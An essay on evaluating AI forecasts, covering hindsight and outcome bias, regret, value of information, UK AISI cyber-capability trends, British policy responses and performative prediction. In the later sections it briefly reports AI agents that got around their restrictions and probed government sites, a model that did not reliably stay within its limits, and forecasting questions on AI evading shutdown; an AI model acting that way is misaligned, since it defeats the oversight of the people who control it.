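Doing nothing was the right plan here, because preparing would have cost 4 and doing nothing cost 3 on average. The forecast is harder to judge. A reviewer should compare it with the baselines and rival forecasts of the same month, and with any tests for bias in the forecaster's record. The fact that the event happened is only modest evidence. If the reviewer thinks a careful reading of the evidence was equally likely to support 30 percent or 60 percent, learning that the event happened raises the probability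 of the 60 percent reading to two thirds.

### How the outcome distorts a review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how likely it looked beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Other groups read false endings, which had the same effect. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than students who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds.

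Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told new groups to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. The outcome also changed which facts people considered important. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

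A distortion of that size can reverse a verdict. An agency whose threshold for acting is a 20 percent risk is right to do nothing when the forecast is 15 percent. If the event then happens and the reviewer's estimate of the odds doubles, the reviewer will think the risk was about 26 percent and conclude that the agency should have acted.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various outcomes were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. This is another reason to work from a saved copy of the forecast.

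This experiment is weaker evidence for hindsight bias than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat it. One, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed. The size of the bias in a real review is therefore uncertain.

Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when they know the exact odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated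 the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias anyway. Four of the eight claimed to have ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher. The original study was small, and the same students rated both the successes and the failures, so many repeated an earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online, without having the same people rate both, and found that outcomes still affected the ratings.

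Baron and Hershey accept that the outcome is useful evidence when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. If the agency recorded its reasons along with its costs, the reviewer needs to infer less from the result.

They also point out that people don't usually hold inquiries into policies that turned out well. A board that reviews only failures will never find the agency that ignored a 30 percent warning, saved the 2 units and got lucky. It would do better to review a random sample of plans and have someone who doesn't know the results judge each file first. Blind judging is hard to arrange for a famous event, but many decisions about AI are obscure enough to allow it.

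### Regret

Regret is what a plan cost minus what the best available plan would have cost, given what happened. The table shows it for the health agency, which could prepare for 2.

| | Rating rises (30%) | Rating doesn't rise (70%) | Average cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Costs 2, regret 0 | Costs 2, regret 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Do nothing | Costs 10, regret 8 | Costs 0, regret 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

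Preparing is the right plan, but seven times in ten it costs 2 more than doing nothing would have. A reviewer who judged each case by its regret would therefore fault the right plan most of the time. If the agency responded by no longer preparing, it would spend 1 more per case on average. Average regret avoids this problem because it equals a plan's average cost minus the average cost of a perfectly informed plan (0.6 here). The amount subtracted is the same for every option, so average regret always ranks plans in the same order as average cost.

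Regret affects people's judgment even when the decision-maker loses nothing. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, though he got $200 either way. Officials who expect this kind of criticism may choose the plan that is easiest to defend afterwards, and those who are blamed for disasters but never for waste will prepare for too much.

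### What better information would have been worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before a decision instead of after it. With perfect information, the health agency would prepare only when the rating was going to rise, at an average cost of 30 percent of 2, or 0.6. Without it, the agency pays 2. The expected value of perfect information is 1.4, the same as the average regret of the best plan.

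Real information is imperfect. Suppose a laboratory offers the agency a test of the newest AI models that comes back positive in 80 percent of cases where the rating will rise and in 20 percent of cases where it won't. The agency would get a positive result with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 percent.

| Test result | Probability | Chance of a rise afterwards | Cheaper choice | Average cost |
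|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38% | 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63% | Prepare | 2 |
| Negative | 62% | 0.06 ÷ 0.62 = 9.7% | Do nothing | 0.97 |

The average cost with the test is 0.38 × 2 + 0.62 × 0.97, or about 1.36. The test is therefore worth 0.64, a little under half as much as perfect information. The agency saves the cost of preparing after a negative result, and this outweighs the occasional loss of 10 when that result is wrong.

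If preparing cost only 0.5, the threshold would be 5 percent. The agency would then prepare even after a negative result, because the chance of a rise would be 9.7 percent, so the test would be worth nothing. Perfect information would still be worth 0.35, because the agency could skip preparing when it knew there would be no rise. If preparing cost more than about 6.3, the agency would do nothing even after a positive result. The test is worth most, 1.26, when preparing costs 3, because the threshold then equals the 30 percent chance of a rise and, without the test, the agency would have no reason to prefer either choice.

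People are poor at recognising tests that can't change a decision. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5 percent chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20 percent. An X-ray was as accurate as the laboratory's test, so a positive result would have raised the chance to only 17 percent. The X-ray was also costly and somewhat dangerous. People still rated the physician positively for ordering it (11.2 if the woman turned out to have cancer and 16.8 if she didn't, on the scale from −30 to 30) and negatively for skipping it (−9.3 and −1.0). An inquiry could easily make the same mistake and blame an agency for not commissioning a study that wouldn't have changed its plan.

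Information is also worthless if it arrives after the plan is fixed. If the test took three months and the budget closed in two, the test result couldn't have helped, however accurate.

Warnings found in the files afterwards need similar care. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor and observed that signals become clear only after the event. A memo predicting the rise may look decisive to a reviewer who has read no others. To judge how much the memo should have changed the forecast, the reviewer has to count the similar memos that were not followed by a rise. If analysts wrote one before 80 percent of rises, but also in 80 percent of cases where no rise followed, the memo should not have changed the forecast.

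### Paying to keep the decision open

An agency can sometimes wait for information before it commits its money. It might hold part of the budget in reserve, or pay a supplier for the right to cancel. The most it should pay to wait is the average cost of deciding now minus the average cost of deciding after the result:

most to pay = min(C, pL) − [P(positive) × min(C′, p₊L) + P(negative) × min(C′, p₋L)]

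C, L and p mean the same as in the cost-loss model. C′ is the price of the precaution after waiting, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the event after a positive and a negative result. Each "min" is the cost of the cheaper option. If waiting changes nothing else, the formula gives 0.64 for the health agency, which is the full value of the test. That sum has to cover everything the agency pays to wait, so if the test costs 0.2, at most 0.44 is left for keeping the funds free.

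Waiting usually does change something else. The table takes one complication at a time.

| Effect of waiting | Average cost after waiting | Most the agency should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Late preparation prevents only 90% of the loss | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| The result has only a 50% chance of arriving before the budget closes | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| The price of preparing rises from 2 to 3 | 1.74 | 0.26 |
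| The price of preparing rises from 2 to 4 | 2.12 | Nothing: prepare now |

The agency should stop waiting once the later price exceeds about 3.7, or once delay would allow more than about 27 percent of the damage. Both limits depend on the accuracy of the test, which the agency may know only roughly. Even so, waiting suits precautions that people can buy quickly at a stable price and is a poor idea for anything that takes years to build.

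The transport agency would have gained more from waiting. It planned to do nothing, so if it made a mistake, it was to spend or give up the money it would have needed after a positive result. With a price of 4, its average cost is 3 without the test and 2.12 with it, so it should have been willing to pay up to 0.88 for the test and a reserve of 4 together.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to set explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. But a trigger helps only if the planner has written down which decision it would change and has kept enough money free to make that change.

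### The search for questions that would change minds

If information is valuable, planners need to know which questions to ask. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the subject. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31.

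The two sides hardly converged. The skeptics' median moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public reacted to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, not the skeptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

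The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four with more care. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened, and the organisers calculated the risk if it didn't.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures expected change in belief rather than savings. It is equivalent to the improvement in logarithmic score that a person expects from learning the answer to a question. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 percent. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 28 percent if AI learns to do this and lower it to 15.7 percent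 if it doesn't. Her expected log loss is 0.500 now and would be 0.490 if she knew whether AI would learn to do this by 2030. Knowing whether the catastrophe would occur would reduce the loss to zero, so the answer about AI provides about 2 percent of the possible reduction.

The table shows some of the highest-ranked questions. The figures are group medians, and each column's median may come from a different person, so the columns aren't exactly consistent with each other.

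| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of an oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
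| The same finding | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Such a question may be informative, but it gives a planner little to watch for, because it leaves out what would persuade those people. The question about METR's finding is more useful, since both sides would respond to the answer. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Participants' personal favourites did better than the shared questions. Half the concerned participants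 had a question worth at least 5 percent as much as an oracle, and half the skeptics had one worth at least 9.5 percent as much.

Many popular subjects of AI forecasts would have done little to change participants' estimates. For example, the median participant on each side wouldn't have changed their estimate at all after learning whether American growth would average 4 percent a year, or whether AI would write successful apps and academic reviews without human help. One likely reason is that the two sides already agreed about long-run capability. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

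These rankings are rough. With 22 people and mostly ten-minute forecasts, only a few questions stayed near the top when the organisers allowed for chance. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several surprises. The skeptics' expected changes also had to be small, because someone who puts an event's probability at 0.1 percent can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent.

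A change of belief can leave every decision unchanged. One skeptic said that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. Suppose a precaution costs 5,000 and would prevent a loss of 1,000,000, so that it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.5 percent. A concerned planner would put that chance at 6 or 32 percent, depending on whether the safety researchers changed their minds, and would pay for the precaution in either case. Whether the researchers change their minds is the question that moves this planner's beliefs most, but the answer has no value for this decision.

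A skeptical planner would start with an estimate of about 0.11 percent and do nothing. If METR reported the dangerous capabilities, the estimate would rise to 1 percent, and buying the precaution would save 5,000 on average. The planner gives that report a 1 percent chance, so waiting for it is worth 50. This is small compared with the sums at stake, but more than the concerned planner would gain from a much larger change of belief. Waiting has this value only if the precaution is still available when the report comes out.

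### An audit form

A reviewer can record the answers for one missed forecast on a single page. This form covers the transport agency, and its entries are invented except for the 30 percent forecast and the outcome. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should fill in the first seven rows.

| Entry | Transport agency |
|---|---|
| 1. Forecast used, and the date the plan became costly to change | 30%; 1 March 2025 |
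| 2. Was it reasonable on what people knew then? | Yes: two outside forecasters given the same file said 25% and 35% |
| 3. Cost, preventable loss and threshold, as recorded then | 4, 10 and 40% |
| 4. Was the plan right given the forecast? | Yes: doing nothing cost 3 on average, preparing 4 |
| 5. What better information could have arrived by that date, and at what price? | A test with 80% detection and 20% false alarms, ready in February for 0.3 |
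| 6. Which result would have changed the plan? | A positive one, by raising 30% to 63% |
| 7. Value of the information, less its price and the cost of waiting | 0.88 − 0.3 − 0.1 for holding a reserve = 0.48 |
| 8. Outcome and regret | The rating rose; 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 9. What should change? | Buy the test next time, and keep 4 in reserve until the result arrives |

The agency's mistake is in row 7, where it turned down a test worth more than its price. Buying the test wouldn't have guaranteed a better outcome, because the test misses one in five rises in the rating. After a miss, the agency would have lost the same 10 plus the price of the test.

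## How AI forecasts affect policy

The audit form assumes that the agency used the forecast. With real governments, this is often the hardest part to establish, because ministers also quote forecasts to support decisions they have already made. The evidence of influence is strong if officials cited the forecast, received it before they decided, and then changed their plans, and if other causes explain the change less well. Citations are easy to find but prove little on their own. A change of plan is much stronger evidence, but showing one requires an earlier draft or budget for comparison, which governments seldom publish.

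In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. This shows that the scenario got attention at the top of the American government, but showing influence would require identifying a decision that it changed. Attention was also most of what the scenario was meant to achieve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the hope was to make short timelines feel plausible, or to "at least get people talking specifics about why they disagree". The scenario also depicts the US government drawing AI companies closer in early 2027. If this happens, that part of the scenario will have been correct, but this alone won't show whether the scenario was also persuasive.

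The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has more official standing because more than 30 countries and international organisations named advisers to it, but their involvement too shows only that governments wanted the evidence collected.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber trend

Britain is a better case to study because its government both measured a trend and made policy on the same subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. Human experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are experts' estimates. AISI put the 80 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

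In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and a UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published the figure. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both exceeded the two trends by a wide margin. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which set out all three results in May, left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also warned that the fitted curve is "not a future prediction".

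A planner who needs a number for next year will probably treat the trend as a forecast anyway. The table shows what that planner would have expected in November 2025, starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The four-month row uses a figure that British ministers later quoted.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Time to reach one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 15 months |
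| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 9 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 minutes | 8 months |

A yearly plan based on the eight-month figure would have left hour-long hacking tasks for the following year's plan. On the February figure, models would manage them by August 2026, three months before the plan ends. Forecasts based on the eight-month figure are too low by a factor of about two after one year and more than four after two.

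Progress was faster than both trends implied. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of which takes an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had tested how much its February estimate depended on any one model, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. That test is useful for judging how well past results establish the past trend, but a planner who took 4.1 to 5.0 months as the range for future progress would have been far too confident.

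Attributing any particular plan to the eight-month figure would require evidence that officials used it. The government published a £210 million plan for its own cyber defences in January 2026, when eight months was still the latest public estimate. But TechRepublic's *UK Launches £210M Cyber Action Plan* (2026) reports that serious incidents had risen from 89 to 204 in a year, which is reason enough for such a plan without any forecast.

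### Three British decisions

On 15 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited the trend in a letter to business leaders. They wrote in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously, and told businesses to plan for rapid increases over the next year. AISI had measured only the length of certain hacking tasks under a fixed computing budget, so the ministers' claim was broader than its measurements. Four months is also a little shorter than the February estimate, though the ministers may have had a newer one that included Mythos.

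The letter cites a forecast that existed before it, so it meets two of the conditions for influence, but it doesn't show a change of plan. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the same steps the government recommended against traditional threats: discuss cyber security at board level, get a certificate called Cyber Essentials for basic protections, and sign up for a free warning service. The trend may have made the letter more urgent, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos the week before could also explain the urgency.

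Repeating the old advice may have been right, since in the cost-loss model a precaution that was already worth taking is still worth taking when the risk rises. But because the advice stayed the same, a better estimate of the doubling time would have had no value for this decision.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, soon passed AISI's findings on to operators of essential services, in slightly different terms from the ministers. They had called Mythos "substantially" more capable than earlier models, while Ofcom wrote "incrementally" and then described a clear escalation in the next sentence. Either adverb would have helped little in deciding how much an operator should spend.

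A week after the letter, the government announced £90 million for cyber resilience. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) justified the money by citing a doubling of serious incidents, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems. He didn't mention the doubling time, although he had just signed a letter quoting it. The UK government (2026) said it would spread the money over three years and spend it through existing schemes.

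Much larger sums followed in the October Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £120 million more for AISI, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in important systems. Twelve days earlier, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke of "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees and said that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. He didn't name a prediction or tie one to a sum of money.

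The Budget has several other plausible causes. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the funding with the security incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, which closely matches those incidents. The Straits Times article also mentions serious flaws that AI had found in PHP, a common programming language, but websites began shutting down over these only two days before the announcement, probably too late to affect most of the package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says that the trade body had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury.

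| Decision | Did officials cite a forecast beforehand? | Did their plans change? | Other causes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April letter | Yes, the doubling time | Perhaps the urgency, but not the advice | Mythos | Attention only |
| £90 million in April | Yes, but not as a reason for the money | Yes, more money for existing schemes | Attacks, Mythos | Influence not shown |
| October Budget | Only unnamed "predictions" | Yes, new money and new bodies | Incidents, requests from industry | Influence possible but not shown |

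Forecasts may still have had an effect. Officials may act on a forecast without mentioning it, and a forecast can make them take a later incident more seriously. A Treasury paper that estimated the cost of the Cyber Shield under doubling times of both eight months and 4.7 months would be good evidence of an effect, as would a draft from before February with a smaller sum.

Politicians can also respond to predictions with promises that don't change policy. Narayan proposed a set of protections in the October speech, but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A reviewer who counted the speech as a policy change would credit the predictions with a change that hadn't happened.

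### RAND's advice on acting under uncertainty

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and the same approach could work for AI. Planners would choose futures that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, then look for measures that help in several of them. With AISI's trend, that might mean planning for three scenarios, in which horizons double every eight, 4.7 or three months. Horizons would grow 2.8 times in a year in the slowest scenario and 16 times in the fastest. Expertise in testing AI systems is useful in all three, while a defence that officials review only once a year looks poor in any of them.

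The timing of a policy response should also depend on the issue it addresses. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security measures follow demonstrated capabilities, if possible before a model goes on sale. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts, and help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs, provided governments build the benefit and retraining systems in advance. By this standard, the British ministers were right to react to Mythos itself in April without waiting for agreement about the trend.

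The slow progress of the wider plan is harder to defend. The April letter promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly", and Jarvis's speech promised it for the summer. In mid-October, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that it was still due "soon". At AISI's February rate, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months.

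RAND's reviewers also set out a common argument for acting early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s still has the testing centres and trained staff it paid for. The argument is strongest for spending like this, which is useful even if powerful AI arrives late.

The case for acting early is much weaker for rules that restrict what people can do. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, keep useful defensive tools off the market, and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. Sarma and colleagues add that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution, so they favour measures that are worth having in many scenarios. That is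 sensible, but it doesn't settle difficult cases such as whether to require a licence for training the largest models, where the right answer depends on the timeline. They also concede that under the shortest timelines many of their recommended preparations wouldn't be ready in time.

Large language models drafted most of the RAND text under human direction and checking, as its authors disclose. This matters little for the arguments, which readers can judge for themselves. But the advice combines other people's views, and nobody has tested whether governments that follow it do better.

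### When a trigger's measurement fails

The obvious objection to RAND's recommended reassessment triggers is that they depend on measurements of AI, which often fail when they matter most.

The longest task in AISI's cyber suite, for example, takes an expert 12 hours, so a trigger set at a 24-hour horizon would depend on extrapolating beyond the test. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few human experts have been timed on them. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) because without a limit, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The limit makes the results understate what the models can do, so a trigger based on them would tend to go off late.

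A trigger tied to product launches could also miss improvements between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. A government that tested each model only once, when its developer announced it, would have missed this result. The networks had no active defenders and the model started with access to them, so the result doesn't show what the model could do against a well-protected company.

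Scoring rules also complicate policy triggers. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have met a trigger set at a time horizon of 40 hours, one working week, depended on how METR counted cheating.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. They therefore want indicators to prompt a reassessment without committing anyone to a particular response. But an agency can reassess, find the evidence disputed and carry on as before.

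A planner can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what to do if a test stops being informative. For a cheap precaution, the rule could be to act as soon as the best models get close to full marks, since the test can then no longer show that they are safe. For an expensive or restrictive measure, the rule should instead make a named person responsible for providing a harder test by a fixed date. The trigger will still sometimes be wrong, but planners won't mistake an uninformative test for evidence of safety.

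### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published AI forecast can change what people do about AI, and so may affect the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in the case where people keep updating a predictive model on data that its own predictions have altered.

Suppose a hospital network has a 60 percent chance of a serious AI-assisted attack next year if nobody warns it. For every 10 percentage points of probability in a published warning, the network takes precautions that lower the chance by 5 points. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5p. The table gives the forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better.

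| Published probability | True chance after the warning | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 0.270 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

Suppose a forecaster publishes a 60 percent chance of an attack on hospitals, which is the correct probability if no warning is given. Hospitals act on the warnings, and over many such forecasts, attacks occur only 30 percent of the time. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would wrongly conclude that the forecaster exaggerates the risk.

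If the forecaster responds to that criticism by publishing 30 percent the next year, the hospitals relax their precautions and the chance rises to 45 percent. Publishing 45 percent then lowers it to 37.5 percent. Repeated corrections converge on 40 percent, the only forecast that remains true after people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They prove that repeated updating converges to a stable point if the reaction is weak enough relative to the shape of the scoring rule. In this example, raising the forecast by 10 points must lower the true chance by less than 10 points. If people react more strongly, the forecasts swing further from the stable value with each update until they reach 0 or 100 percent.

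The table also shows that the Brier score is no longer proper here. The forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 42.5 percent, slightly more than the true chance, because the extra alarm pushes that chance further from 50 percent and makes the outcome easier to predict. The gain from overstating the chance is tiny in this case, but the conflict between a good score and a good result is much larger. The hospitals are safest after a warning of 100 percent, which gets by far the worst score. Such warnings wouldn't work for long, since people would soon stop believing a forecaster who called disasters certain when only one in ten happened.

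Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip makers then built their shared plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not match the predicted pace. A correct forecast of this kind is weaker evidence of insight than it looks, although it may have been very useful for coordinating the industry.

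An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by choosing a target that the audience can't easily affect. If British companies heed the April letter and attacks fall, a forecast of many attacks will look wrong. Better passwords at those companies won't affect AISI's trend in how long a task models can complete in tests, although the companies that build the models can affect it.

### What a pause does to a forecast

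OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, describes a two-week pause in August in some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Later that month, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), it announced a much broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models after its agents had got around their restrictions. It then shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

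OpenAI was reacting to the behaviour of its own systems, so these decisions aren't evidence that a forecast persuaded it. They do show how such decisions affect forecasts that were already open. The questions in this table are invented.

| Question asked in August 2026 | Result | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Will the public get GPT-6.1 Astra in October? | No | Whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the company's caution |
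| Will the public get it in October if OpenAI doesn't delay it over safety? | Void | Whether it would otherwise have come out on time |
| Will OpenAI delay a major release over safety in 2026? | Yes | How capable the model is |
| Will any OpenAI model, released or not, pass a named test by December? | Depends on access to unreleased models | Whether it would have passed sooner without the pauses |

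Splitting the forecast this way prevents readers from mistaking a missed release for a halt in progress. A forecaster who expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October was wrong about the release, and a planner waiting to buy it can fairly count that as a miss, but the miss does not show that OpenAI's models had stopped improving. The wording still needs care, because a rule that voids a question after "a pause of more than two weeks" would lead to disputes over whether August counted.

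Voiding questions when a company pauses can also bias a forecaster's record, because companies are more likely to pause when their models have become alarmingly capable. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a company pauses in 60 percent of fast years but only 10 percent of slow ones. Among the years without a pause, 31 percent are fast (0.20 ÷ 0.65). The right answer to "how likely is fast progress if nobody pauses?" is therefore 31 percent, even though it would be 50 percent if companies were unable to pause. A forecaster who answered 50 percent would appear to overestimate fast progress, because most of the fast years would have been voided and left out of the score.

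Conditional questions are still useful before a decision. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8. METR then asked for the probability if tests showed AI beating human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18. That result would bring the two groups much closer together, which is a good reason for a government to pay for such a test. Neither group would have learned much from high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of the forecasters already expected them.

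The same survey shows that people can agree about AI and still be far from agreeing about policy. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme effects on society, including a disaster on the scale of COVID, were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up didn't close that gap. The exact medians are unreliable because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

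METR's conditions were test results. When the condition is a policy, as Sarma and colleagues would like, an evaluator can score only the forecast for the policy that the government adopts. If a policy applies to many separate cases, however, the government can assign it at random, and an evaluator can then score forecasts both with and without it. For example, a government could choose by lottery which small companies it helps to improve their cyber security, and ask forecasters beforehand how many attacks each group would suffer. OpenAI's September pause has no comparison group, so an evaluator can never score a forecast of what OpenAI's models would have been able to do by Christmas without the pause.

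## How AI forecasts affect investment and capacity plans

To plan from a capability forecast, a company that builds data centres also has to guess whether the new capability will be useful, how many customers will want it, what they will pay, how much computing capacity they will need and whether enough electricity will be available. Each guess builds on the one before, so the company can spend far too much or too little even if the capability forecast is right.

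| Link | How it can fail even if the capability arrives on time |
|---|---|
| Capability to usefulness | Businesses have no safe way to run the new systems |
| Usefulness to demand | Customers find an older or cheaper model good enough |
| Demand to revenue | Prices fall faster than use grows |
| Revenue to computing capacity | Each task needs less computing than before, or the chips come late |
| Computing capacity to electricity | The grid connection isn't ready |

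Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey came close on several benchmarks but predicted only about half the actual revenue, so their error was in the middle of this chain.

Even with an accurate forecast of demand, a revenue forecast can be wrong if it ignores falling prices. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. After a drop that large, use has to grow 34-fold to keep revenue level. Someone who correctly predicted tenfold growth in use but assumed steady prices would have expected ten times the revenue, but revenue would have fallen by 70 percent. This calculation overstates the decline for the leading companies, whose customers often move to newer and more expensive models.

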